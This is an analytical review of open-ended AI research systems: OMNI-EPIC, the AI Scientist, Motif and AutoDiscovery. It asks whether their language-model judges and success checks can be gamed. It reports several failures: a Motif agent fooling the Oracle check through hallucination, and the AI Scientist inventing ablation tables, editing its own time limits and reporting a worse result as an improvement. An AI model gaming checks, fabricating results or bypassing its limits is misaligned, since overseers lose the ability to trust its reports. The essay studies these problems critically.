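OMNI-EPIC lets a language model invent the tasks and write the simulated worlds in which robots practice them. Its main experiments use a small wheeled robot called R2D2, which can drive, turn and jump. A new task goes through five stages:

1. **Task generator.** The system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves similar ones, five that robots have learned and five that they have failed. Claude 3 Opus, a model made by Anthropic, reads these and describes a new task in English.
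2. **Environment code.** Claude 3 Opus turns the description into a Python program that builds the world, rewards the robot and checks whether it has succeeded. If the program doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
3. **Second judge.** GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and answers whether it is interesting. If the answer is no, the system discards the task.
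4. **Training.** A robot practices the task for two million steps, starting from the skills learned on the most similar completed task.
5. **Success detector.** The success check in the generated program decides whether the robot has learned the task. After a failure the system can revise the world and try again, and a task that still defeats the robot enters the archive as failed.

Stage 3 is called the second judge because the generator in stage 1 is already prompted to produce interesting tasks. Faldor and colleagues give two reasons for having both. The generator is given only a small part of the archive, so it may reinvent a task stored elsewhere in it. They also expect language models to be better at evaluating tasks than inventing them.

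OMNI-EPIC relies on the generator to choose a suitable difficulty from examples of success and failure, instead of calculating learning progress as OMNI did. In one run, Faldor and colleagues removed the request for learnable tasks from the generator's prompt and asked only for interesting and novel ones, with rich worlds that are fun to watch. The robots learned none of the resulting tasks, compared with 16 in the main run that the paper shows. These are single runs, and the new prompt differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that asking for interesting tasks can easily produce impossible ones.

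### Results, and the one check against people

Faldor and colleagues ran the system in two ways. In long runs, they skipped training and assumed that robots could complete every task, which let them generate 200 tasks quickly. Starting from three tasks (crossing a bridge, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal), the system generated others including a construction-site cleanup, a search-and-rescue mission in a two-storey building and a football match against another robot. In five shorter runs, they trained robots on the tasks.

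The OMNI-EPIC paper compares the full system with a version without an archive and a version without a model of interestingness. To measure diversity, it places the tasks from the long runs on a two-dimensional map according to the similarity of their text and code, then counts how many squares each version filled. OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more squares than either alternative. In the shorter runs, the differences were not always significant.

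The diversity measure doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, so gaming the second judge would not automatically have raised it. But the version without a model of interestingness lacked both the second judge and the prompt's request for interesting tasks, so the comparison can't separate the second judge's effect from that of a better prompt. A map of text and code can also show only that tasks differ, and uninteresting tasks, such as arranging silverware in different ways, can differ too.

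The long run contains an example of this problem, a cluster of tasks in which the robot fetches objects and brings them back. Faldor and colleagues describe these tasks as interesting variations. They take place outdoors, in connected rooms or on two levels joined by a ramp, and they differ in how many objects the robot must fetch and whether it has three minutes or five. Changes of setting may teach a robot something new, and the paper argues that such variety could make agents more robust. But in Crafter, a boring task was defined as one that involved collecting several objects instead of one. A person would have to look at the tasks to decide whether they are useful exercises or near-copies.

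A second measure counts the tasks that a system creates and then solves, excluding those that are too easy or too hard. Faldor and colleagues added the requirement that a language model judge the task interesting given the tasks already solved. OMNI-EPIC scored highest with and without this requirement. The count without it is more useful evidence, because the requirement makes the measure depend partly on the same kind of judgment that had already filtered the tasks. The requirement also excluded none of the tasks that OMNI-EPIC's robots learned, which is consistent with the tasks all being good, but also with both judges having the same blind spots.

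The paper checks its success detector against human judgment. Fifty participants watched videos of robots attempting tasks and said whether the robots had succeeded. They agreed with the detector 72.7% of the time. They did not rate how interesting the tasks were, so this figure does not show how accurate the second judge is.

The code printed in the paper shows how disagreements about success can arise. In the construction-site task, the description tells the robot to pick up bricks, metal and planks and put each in the right bin. The program counts an object as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once the object then touches the correct bin, so pushing a brick against the outside of the bin is enough. In another task, a robot must knock over a tower until no block rests on another. The program compares only the heights of the highest and lowest blocks, so a stack of two could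 pass. A robot that benefited from either flaw would be exploiting the coded success check, not the judge of interestingness. But the archive would record a skill that the robot doesn't have, and later prompts would present it to the generator as an example of success.

### Gaming is possible in OMNI-EPIC, but nobody has observed it

A judge's verdict now determines which of the generator's tasks are kept, which is the first condition for gaming. The system discards a task if the judge rejects it. Otherwise the robot trains on the task, which then enters the archive whether or not the robot learned it, and may serve as an example for new tasks. If some style of description tended to win approval, it could spread through these examples without any change to the generator.

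Such a style is also plausible. The second judge reads the program before any training, and the programs printed in the paper have the task description at the top. Under the judge's prompt, a task can count as interesting just by being novel, creative or surprising, useful to people, not too easy, or "fun or engaging to watch". The generator's prompt lists most of the same qualities. A description of an exciting rescue mission could satisfy the judge even if the robot spends its time driving towards a box, much as it did in earlier tasks. Nobody has tested whether GPT-4o's verdicts are vulnerable to this.

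There is no sign that the search drifted towards such descriptions, and several features of the design would have slowed any drift. OMNI-EPIC never trains the generator on the verdicts, so it avoids the arrangement that Zhang and colleagues warned about. The archive does not record rejected tasks, so the generator gets no direct information about what the judge rejects. The judge also rejected very few tasks. In the main run with training, it accepted 22 of 23, of which the robots learned 16 and failed at 6, so even a generator whose tasks were always accepted could hardly have raised the acceptance rate.

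Faldor and colleagues describe a different possible failure, in which the generator could keep alternating between types of task that the judge rejects as too similar to earlier ones. The archive doesn't store rejected tasks, so the generator would have no signal to stop. They consider this unlikely, given the randomness of the process. It would be almost the opposite of gaming, because the search would get stuck on tasks the judge rejects.

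These results come from short runs, and the experimenters weren't looking for gaming. A suitable experiment would run OMNI-EPIC for much longer, alongside a control that rejects the same number of tasks at random. People who didn't know which system had produced each task would then rate both archives. If the judged archive used more and more promotional language while its ratings stayed about the same as the control's, there would be good reason to suspect gaming.

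### Later systems

Later papers on generated training worlds also cite OMNI-EPIC. *PlayTrain* (2026) deals with JavaScript games written by language models, and *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) deals with generated environments for navigation agents. The citations don't mean that either system uses the same kind of judge.

Two of OMNI-EPIC's own authors have since worked on a system that selects its tasks without a verdict on interestingness. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, criticize earlier methods, including OMNI-EPIC, for treating environments as separate challenges and not building a sequence that sustains progress. Their system, DiCode, trains an agent to play Craftax, a complex survival game, on simpler levels that a language model writes as code. It chooses which existing level to build on by a grounded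 measure, meaning a score obtained by running or testing something:

learnability = p(1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate on the level. The score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always fails or always succeeds. For a level to qualify, the agent must succeed on it at least 50% of the time and still fail more than three-quarters of the time on any levels already derived from it. The language model reads the chosen level and the agent's results, then writes a new level. The only check on the new level before training is a short trial to make sure the code runs.

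DiCode achieved an average score 17% higher than the best competing method and won some late-game fights that agents trained by other methods never won. This shows that generated tasks can be useful without a separate judge of interestingness. But Craftax gives DiCode a fixed goal, an advantage that an open-ended search lacks. The agent spends 20% of its training on the full game, and the language model receives those results when it designs the next level. The learnability score alone would not exclude a pointless level of the right difficulty, just as learning progress did not exclude the silverware.

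Using success rates also caused a problem. Craftax rewards simple actions such as eating and collecting resources. Without a special incentive, agents gathered these easy rewards and ignored the level's goal. Their success rate was then low even on levels they could have completed, so the language model couldn't tell whether a level was too hard or the agent was ignoring its goal. The agents were exploiting the game's reward rather than fooling a judge, but the misleading success rates would still have misdirected the search. Mitsides and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus for reaching the level's goal, worth at least twice the agent's average score in the full game.

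## How the AI Scientist judges its own ideas and papers

DiCode could do without a judge of interestingness partly because Craftax supplies a score. Research has no such score. The AI Scientist, a program that invents machine-learning ideas, tests them and writes papers about them, relies on language models to decide whether an idea is new and whether a paper is good. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) present the program as a step towards open-ended science, in which a system would keep building on its own discoveries, and cite OMNI and OMNI-EPIC as precedents for its growing archive of ideas. The program judges its own work in several ways, but in the 2024 runs only the novelty check could stop an idea.

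### One idea's path through the 2024 system

The system starts from a template, a small working experiment written by people. One template trains diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into data, to reproduce simple shapes such as a dinosaur. In the sixth round of a run with this template, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed splitting the denoising network into two branches, one for overall structure and one for local detail.

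The model rated its own idea 9 out of 10 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty. The system stores these ratings with the idea, and the model reads the stored ideas when it proposes the next one, but the system never keeps or discards an idea because of its ratings. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) describes an independent trial in which the ratings made no apparent difference to what the system did. Lu and colleagues themselves note that the model tends to overrate its ideas.

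The same model then checked whether the idea was novel. It searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds and decided whether the idea was too close to anything it found. The system drops any idea that fails this check, but the denoising idea passed.

Aider, a coding assistant, then edited the template and ran up to five experiments per idea, planning each one after reading the results of the last. The system drops an idea if its code keeps failing. The code for this idea ran, and a measure of error on the dinosaur shape fell by 12.8%. On another shape the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the finished paper reported as a "3.3% improvement".

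Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviewed the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It wrote five reviews, combined them into one, gave the paper an overall score of 5 and recommended rejection, which had no consequences. In the full design, review scores join the archive, which the model can use when proposing later ideas. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind the project, described a "continuous feedback loop" in its announcement. In the reported runs, however, Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for the reviews, so that more of the work could run in parallel, and saw no fall in the average review score. The feedback may therefore have taught the model little about pleasing the reviewer, although runs of about fifty ideas are short.

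Lu and colleagues did twelve runs, pairing each of four language models with each of three templates. The runs produced 616 ideas. The novelty check removed 101 of them, failed experiments removed about twice as many (198), and 27 more failed at the writing stage, which left 290 papers. Each model checked its own ideas, and the share that passed ranged from 70% for Llama 3.1 to 95% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures don't show whether Claude had more original ideas or judged them more leniently.

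### How well the reviewer matched human decisions

Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022 and compared its decisions with the conference's. The human benchmark comes from a different conference, NeurIPS 2021, where two committees independently judged some of the same papers. In the table, false acceptances are the share of rejected papers that the reviewer accepted, and false rejections are the share of accepted papers that it rejected. Balanced accuracy is the average of the reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected papers.

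| Reviewer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 73% | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Rejecting every paper | 59% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, its own decision | 70% | 60% | 4% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, with a threshold score of 6 | 66% | 65% | 31% | 39% |

GPT-4o's accuracy of 70% is close to the human figure, but it achieved this mostly by rejecting papers, including three-quarters of those the conference had accepted. The threshold makes the reviewer more balanced and also much more permissive. The conference had accepted about 205 of the 500 papers. With the threshold, the reviewer would accept about 125 of those and 91 of the other 295, so about 42% of the papers it accepted would be ones the conference had rejected.

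Lu and colleagues also found that the scores of two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.14, while GPT-4o's score and the average human score had a correlation of 0.18. Both correlations are weak, but they conclude that GPT-4o agrees with the average reviewer more closely than individual reviewers agree with each other. This comparison favors GPT-4o, because averaging several scores removes some of the noise. If the scores of any two reviewers correlate at 0.14, one reviewer's score should correlate at about 0.21, which is also weak, with the average of three others. GPT-4o therefore did no better by this measure than one more human reviewer probably would have.

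Two features of the test may have made the reviewer look better than it was. First, the papers were old enough that GPT-4o might have seen them in training, although a preliminary check found no sign that language models had memorized the reviews. Second, the rejected papers were original submissions, while the accepted ones were final versions, which authors usually revise after review, and GPT-4o could have picked up on the revisions.

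The decisions also depended heavily on which model reviewed the papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that the conference had rejected, whereas GPT-4o-mini rejected 94% of those the conference had accepted. Lu and colleagues had to raise Claude's acceptance threshold to 8 to get sensible decisions.

### Why accuracy on human papers may not carry over

People wrote the 500 ICLR papers without trying to get high scores from GPT-4o. A reviewer that does well on those papers may do worse on papers from the AI Scientist, and worse still if the system keeps the papers that the reviewer scores highly.

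One reason is that generated papers have unusual faults. A reviewer of human work can usually assume that the authors ran the experiments they describe. The AI Scientist's denoising paper named the wrong graphics processors, because the model had no information about which ones it had used. Some of its language-modeling experiments accidentally gave the trained model access to the text it was supposed to predict, which made the results look impressive. The reviewer receives only the text of the paper, so it is unlikely to detect these faults. Giving the reviewer the logs and code as well might help.

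Good presentation may also be a weaker sign of good research in generated papers than in human ones. People have to work to write clear, well-structured papers, so good writing may be a fair sign that they were careful elsewhere too. A language model can write fluently about any result, including a bad one. If GPT-4o had relied on fluency to tell good ICLR papers from poor ones, its validation figures would have looked fine, but fluency would be a poor guide to the quality of the AI Scientist's papers.

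Selection makes either problem worse. Suppose a poor paper has a 31% chance of acceptance, which is the reviewer's false acceptance rate with the threshold. If the reviewer's errors on different versions of the paper were independent, a system that wrote ten versions would have a 98% chance of getting at least one accepted. The errors are probably correlated, since the versions share most of their content, so the real chance would be lower. It would still be well above 31% unless the reviewer almost always made the same decision on all ten versions.

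The 2024 results also show that a reviewer can be stricter on generated papers. Average scores in the twelve runs ranged from 2.00 to 4.05, and the best paper reached 6 in only one run. The reviewer clearly accepted fewer than 31% of the AI Scientist's papers. But no run selected papers by their scores, so these figures can't show how reliable the reviewer would be under such selection.

### AI Scientist-v2 and its workshop papers

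The second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), removes the templates and writes its experiments from scratch. The model can now search the literature while it is still forming an idea and revise the idea in response. A separate pass-or-fail check is no longer central, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, had to add a final verdict to v2's prompt before they could test it as a novelty check.

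The larger change is in the experiments. The 2024 system worked through its experiments in a line, but v2 grows a tree of alternative versions:

1. A language model plans an experiment and writes the code, and the system runs it. If the code fails, the system marks the version as buggy.
2. If the code works, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images inspects the plots. If it finds a missing legend, an unclear label or a misleading display, the system also marks the version as buggy.
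3. A language model chooses which working versions to develop further, based on their measured performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The system also picks some buggy versions at random to repair.
4. At the end of each of four stages, a language model picks the best version, and the next stage starts from it.

The four stages are getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, carrying out the main research plan, and removing components to see which ones matter. Model verdicts now direct the research at every stage, so v2 meets the first condition for gaming. It plausibly meets the second condition too, since a version with neater plots might be selected even if its results are no sounder. But selection also depends on measured performance, and it lasts only for one project, so a bad habit has less time to spread than it would in a permanent archive.

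Yamada and colleagues tested v2 on human reviewers by submitting three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organizers' agreement. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", focused on negative results. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in roughly the top 45% and above the acceptance threshold. The other two scored below the threshold. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as they had arranged beforehand.

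This was a success with human reviewers, but it is weak evidence about v2's own verdicts because people did much of the selecting. The system produced about forty ideas, and the researchers picked three. They ran each idea several times and submitted the best manuscript from each, without editing the text or code. The workshop was also fairly easy to get into, accepting about 70% of submissions, and the researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

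The successful paper tested whether a particular penalty during training would help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and found that it didn't. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. The workshop reviewers mainly asked for a better explanation of the method and tests on more kinds of networks and tasks. Human reviewers, like GPT-4o, can therefore miss a weakness in the code.

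### The 2026 paper and its new reviewer

In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, 2026), Lu, Lu and colleagues describe both versions of the system and introduce a new reviewer based on OpenAI's o4-mini. They tested it on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a separate set from 2025, too recent for the model to have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on the older papers and 66% on the newer ones, compared with 66% for the human committee. The small drop suggests that familiarity with the older papers did not help it much.

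The o4-mini reviewer and the human committee have equal balanced accuracy but make very different mistakes. The committee falsely accepted 17% of rejected papers and falsely rejected 52% of accepted ones. On the 2025 papers, o4-mini falsely accepted 52% and falsely rejected 17%. It is therefore about three times as likely as the committee to let a bad paper through, though much less likely to miss a good one.

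The automated reviewer's tendency to accept bad papers would be a problem for an open-ended search that produces mostly weak ones. Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers, of which 100 deserve acceptance, and both error rates carry over. A committee like the one at NeurIPS would accept 48 of the good papers and 153 of the bad ones, so 24% of the papers in the archive would be good. The automated reviewer would accept 83 good papers and 468 bad ones, so only 15% would be good. The automated reviewer would still be the better choice if missing a good idea were far worse than keeping several bad ones.

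Lu and colleagues used the new reviewer to compare versions of the AI Scientist. Papers scored higher when a newer language model wrote them and when the system had a larger budget for experiments. The researchers take the first trend as a strong sign that future versions will be substantially more capable. This may well be right, since newer models are better at coding and many of the early failures were coding failures. But newer models also write more persuasively, and the reviewer's scores could have risen for either reason. Outside reviewers saw only three papers, too few to check the trend, and the average score for each language model is based on only three or six papers.

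The reviewer's verdicts still did not guide the system from one discovery to the next. But if developers picked the highest-scoring settings by hand, the system could come to fit the reviewer's preferences without receiving any scores itself. In the University of British Columbia article *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, says further research could make possible a system that builds on its own earlier discoveries.

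### Independent tests

Beel and colleagues tried the 2024 system, running on GPT-4o, on a topic they chose: reducing the energy used by recommender systems, which are programs that suggest films or products. They supplied two starting ideas and the system produced ten more. Its novelty check passed all twelve, although several were well known. One was micro-batching, an established way of training on small portions of data at a time. Another was adjusting the learning rate during training, which Beel and colleagues had supplied as a starting idea, knowing that it wasn't new.

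Beel and colleagues suggest that the novelty check relies on matching keywords and doesn't really combine what it finds. The system treats an idea as novel when its searches turn up no clear match, so a poor search leads to a favorable verdict. However, the check had rejected some ideas in earlier trials, and twelve ideas in one field are too few to estimate an error rate. Some of the ideas might also have counted as new applications to recommender systems, though Beel and colleagues considered these incremental at best.

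They also tested the automated reviewer. It rejected all seven papers the system finished, which was probably right, since four of them contained wrong or invented numbers. But it mostly gave other reasons, such as the use of a single small dataset, and it missed the most serious flaws. It also rejected nine of ten human papers, including five that conferences had accepted, and the only one it accepted was a paper that human reviewers had rejected. The result on human papers is not far from what the original validation would lead one to expect, since GPT-4o without a threshold had already rejected 76% of accepted papers there.

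In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the novelty checks of both versions, along with five others. They rewrote recent published papers as new proposals in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring around a different theoretical starting point. Each check received a proposal and a list of earlier papers. It should have rejected the proposal when the original paper was on the list and passed it otherwise. The checks should also have passed a second set, made up of ideas that a language model had generated and whose contributions later appeared, at least in part, in papers by human researchers.

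The checks that caught the most copies also tended to reject the most ideas that researchers later pursued. A stricter check could therefore have stopped more of the familiar techniques, such as micro-batching, but might also have rejected some good ideas. This trade-off may be avoidable. Liu and colleagues built their own check, which compares a proposal's individual claims with earlier work, and report that it caught 97% of the copies and wrongly rejected only 1.5% of the ideas that researchers later pursued. They designed both the check and the test, so an independent trial would be valuable.

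Their results also don't measure exactly what the AI Scientist's users experienced, because they ran every model-based check on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than GPT-4o, and replaced literature searches with a fixed list of papers. This tests how well a model judges novelty when it has access to the relevant paper. If Beel and colleagues are right that the original system searched badly, a better judge alone would not have solved the problem.

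### Errors without evidence of exploitation

This evidence shows that the AI Scientist's judges make mistakes, but not that their verdicts cause the system to drift towards those mistakes. In the 2024 design, the model proposes its ideas before the novelty check filters them, so the verdicts could not have taught it to disguise old ideas during a run. Micro-batching passed because the check failed to recognize it, and it would probably have passed even if it had been the first idea the system ever proposed.

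The false claims in the papers had other causes too. An early version of the writing prompt always required ablation studies, experiments that remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. The system hadn't always run any, and it sometimes invented a whole table of results. Lu and colleagues fixed this by telling it to report only results it had observed. The system had invented the tables in response to the ablation requirement, and no reviewer's score had rewarded them. It also sometimes edited its own time limits, which bypassed a restriction in the code but involved no judge.

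The tables could have become a form of gaming. The automated review of the denoising paper listed insufficient ablation studies as a weakness. A reviewer that marks papers down for lacking such studies, but can't tell real ones from invented ones, might give a higher score to a paper with an invented table. If those scores had decided which papers went into the archive as examples, more papers could have included invented tables.

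In v2, model verdicts do select between versions of an experiment, so exploitation is most likely to appear there, but the cause of any apparent exploitation would need careful checking. Code that lets test data overlap with training data tends to produce better measured performance, and the model that picks the best version takes performance into account. If v2 began to favor such code, the main fault would lie in the contaminated test, because the model would be correctly preferring the higher of two misleading numbers. Gaming the judge would look more like plots that steadily improve while the experiments behind them stay equally weak. A random control like the one for OMNI-EPIC would test for this by picking randomly among the working versions in half of the runs.

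## Rewards for what a model sees as progress

The AI Scientist's judges evaluate ideas, experiments and papers. A language model's opinion can also serve as a reward, a number that a system receives as it works and tries to increase. Researchers often describe such rewards as measures of progress, but they use "progress" in three senses.

OMNI measures progress as a change in an agent's success rate. Motif, which trains agents to play the computer game NetHack, instead rewards a model's impression of progress. The model rates the message "The door opens." as a sign that the game is going well, even if the agent has opened doors a thousand times before. AutoDiscovery, which tests hypotheses on scientific datasets, rewards a change in a model's beliefs. For example, the model may rate a claim as probably true, then rate it as probably false when given the results of an experiment.

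Only the success rate is a grounded measure. An impression of progress can be wrong, and a belief can change because it was poor to begin with.

### How Motif works

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that generates a new dungeon each time. Players descend through levels full of monsters, and an agent that starts from nothing may play for a very long time before it does anything useful. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, tried to supply the missing common sense from a language model, in three steps:

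1. They collected the short messages that NetHack displayed while earlier agents played. Llama 2, a language model made by Meta, read about 500,000 pairs of messages and picked the better one in each pair, or neither. Its instructions described it as a "judge of good gameplaying and progress". The default prompt also told it to prefer agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs.
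2. They trained a small neural network, the reward model, to give each message a number r that reproduces these choices. The predicted chance that Llama 2 prefers message 1 to message 2 is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). If a message about a door has r = 2 and one about bumping into a wall has r = 0, the chance is 88%.
3. A new agent plays the game and learns from the reward model's numbers. The system ignores the lower-scoring half of messages and divides the rest by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in that game. The second "The door opens." therefore earns an eighth as much as the first.

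The agent can also receive a reward from the game itself, and the system adds the two together:

total reward = α₁ · (reward from the model's preferences) + α₂ · (reward from the task)

In the tasks of reaching a particular place or character, α₁ was 0.1, α₂ was 10, and success earned a task reward of 50. The task reward was therefore much larger than the reward from the model's preferences, but the agent received only the latter until it succeeded.

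An agent that learned only from Llama 2's preferences reached a higher game score than one that learned from the score itself. The game calculates the score without a language model, so this is solid evidence that the preferences tracked real progress. The default prompt mentions the score, but agents also did well when the researchers removed all hints about how to play.

What counted as progress still depended heavily on the prompt. A prompt that favored gold made agents collect 106% more of it. One that favored combat led to 150% more kills and also raised the reward for messages about attacking the agent's own pet.

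Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages, an irrelevant feature that a search could exploit. They don't report that agents learned to seek out long messages, which would have been fairly hard because the game writes the messages and agents can only choose their actions.

A clearer failure appeared when the researchers removed the discount for repeated messages. The preferences encouraged agents to interact with armor and weapons, as a human player would, but the agents had no action for using these objects and got stuck in endless loops trying to use them. This comes close to gaming the judge, since the agents pursued what the model preferred without making progress. But the main fault was in how the system added up the verdicts, because Llama 2 had compared only single messages and had not judged whether seeing the same message repeatedly was still progress.

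### The hallucinated Oracle

The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues report a success rate of about 30%, and a later account by Dharna and colleagues gives 40%. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Yet when the researchers watched the agent play, it almost never went past the first level.

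Instead, the agent stayed alive, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which makes a player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. The agent then approached another monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. The monster might eventually look like the Oracle. When it did, the program that checks the task detected the Oracle's symbol next to the agent and recorded a success.

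The agent had gamed this program, not the language model. The program did not check whether the agent was hallucinating, and nobody had asked Llama 2 whether the agent had found the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues later closed the loophole without changing the judge, by having the program count success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Motif's agents could still complete the task, though less often.

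The model's preferences may still have helped the agent find the loophole. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected that the extra reward made the agent explore more deeply and encounter rarer parts of the game. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behavior alone but bad behavior together. The messages that the reward model rated most highly suggest a more specific explanation, since they include several about killing monsters and two that offer the player a corpse to eat. An agent that learned to kill monsters and eat them would be fairly likely to try a yellow mold eventually, although the researchers didn't test this.

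Agents that learned only from the task reward never found the trick, but this is weak evidence about the role of the model's preferences. Those agents didn't find the real Oracle either, so they may have been too unskilled to do anything the check would accept.

In a more informative test, the researchers reworded Llama 2's prompt but kept nearly the same meaning. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. With the resulting preferences, the agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The task reward and the faulty check had not changed, so the difference presumably came from the preferences. The two prompts gave similar results on the task of raising the game score.

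The new wording shouldn't be considered a fix, because nobody could have told from the two prompts which one would lead an agent to eat hallucinogenic mold. A larger judge didn't prevent the problem either. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 produced agents that completed the Oracle task far more consistently than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did. Since agents given the default prompt mostly completed the task by hallucinating, the larger judge may have made the exploit more common.

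### Rewarding a change of belief

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewards a hypothesis for changing a language model's beliefs. The paper argues against asking a model what is interesting, because even human scientists disagree about that. The system starts with a dataset, such as measurements of freshwater fish, and no research question. A language model proposes an experiment and predicts the outcome, and the system then writes and runs code to test the prediction on the data.

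To measure a belief, the system asks the model many times whether the hypothesis is true. It asks n times before the experiment and n times after showing the model the results. Let k₁ and k₂ be the number of times the model answers "true" before and after. The system represents each belief as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each probability between 0 and 1 is:

before = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

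after = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

surprise = D_KL(after ‖ before)

The original system counts a surprise only if the average belief crosses 0.5. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the experiment and k₂ times out of 30 after it.

| "True" answers after the results (k₂) | Average belief before | Average belief after | Outcome |
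|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25/32 = 0.78 | 40/62 = 0.65 | no surprise counted |
| 3 | 25/32 = 0.78 | 28/62 = 0.45 | surprise of about 7.6 |

A belief that starts above 0.5 crosses over only if k₁ + k₂ is no more than n. If a model answered "true" all 30 times beforehand, it would have to answer "false" all 30 times afterwards. So the rule is hardest to satisfy for the model's firmest beliefs, although overturning one of those would be the most striking result. In February 2026 the team replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in the average.

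The search arranges its hypotheses in a tree and develops new ones from existing branches. It favors branches that have produced many surprises, with a bonus for those it has hardly explored. In runs of 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, it found 5–29% more surprises than competing search methods. This shows that the search is good at surprising the model, but it doesn't show that the findings are worth having.

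Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the model's surprises surprised people. Three raters assessed each of 1,620 hypotheses, drawn from searches that used four different rewards. When the search rewarded belief shifts, 67% of the model's surprises also surprised people. The other three rewards came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and the figures were 11%, 15% and 21%, respectively.

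The raters, whom the paper calls domain experts, were not necessarily experts in the subjects of the hypotheses they rated. The team recruited them online and required a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or the natural sciences, but the datasets also cover economics and behavioral science. Raters typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. The paper reports figures of 64%, 66% and 62% for raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the data. All three are below the overall 67%, so the overall figure must come from combining the ratings in some other way.

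However, people did not find surprising hypotheses more interesting. Their average interest ratings were almost the same under all four rewards, from 0.73 to 0.76 out of 1.

### Surprise at what is already known

A badly calibrated model, one whose confidence doesn't match how often it is right, could be surprised by something well known. Suppose a model gives a low probability to the claim that older patients in a dataset have more heart disease. The data show that they do, the model raises its estimate, and the search earns a reward for a fact that doctors already know. The search may then explore the same branch further.

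Nobody appears to have counted how often this happens. A third of AutoDiscovery's surprises did not surprise people. Some of these may have been familiar facts, but raters could also have guessed correctly about things they didn't know. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that surprising a model is only a proxy for novelty to humans, and suggest adding information from the scientific literature.

The researchers did find problems with how models report beliefs. In one test, GPT-4o's average belief in the claim "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" was 0.96. After they showed it 25 statements for the claim and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, as though it had no prior belief. AutoDiscovery's formula includes the earlier answers and gives 0.74, so the system would not count this as a surprise. The researchers also concluded that true-or-false answers exaggerate moderate beliefs. The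 system now offers five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and lets the model decline to comment when it has no relevant knowledge.

Mistakes in the experiments can also produce surprises. A search that tests 500 hypotheses on one dataset will find some patterns by chance, and these are more likely than real patterns to contradict a sensible belief. The model would be right to rate such a result as surprising, and the error would be in the experiment. Two annotators judged that the code had carried out the planned experiment in 98% of cases, but they checked only 175 experiments on one dataset, and code that follows the plan can still produce chance findings.

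The best-documented problem, a new form of the silverware problem, is that a result can count as surprising even when the search has already found something similar. AutoDiscovery asks the model about each hypothesis without telling it about earlier results, so a slight variation on a previous discovery can count as surprising again. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, showed experts in neuroscience and social science some of the system's hypotheses alongside the most similar earlier results. The experts judged that earlier results were informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

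The researchers then gave the model up to 25 similar earlier results before asking for its initial belief. The number of surprises fell by about 37%, from an average of 85 per 200 hypotheses to 53. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones appeared where the earlier results had pushed the model's belief in the wrong direction.

The repeats would be a sign of gaming only if the reward had driven the search towards them. Agarwal and colleagues came close to testing this by changing the reward so that it no longer rewarded surprises that earlier results had made predictable. The change barely affected the number of genuine surprises in one test and had inconsistent effects in a larger one, so the repeats probably came mostly from how the system proposed and selected hypotheses. Removing duplicates, filtering out predictable hypotheses and favoring unfamiliar ones raised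 the number of genuine surprises by about 31%, though the researchers measured this using the model's beliefs, not human ratings.

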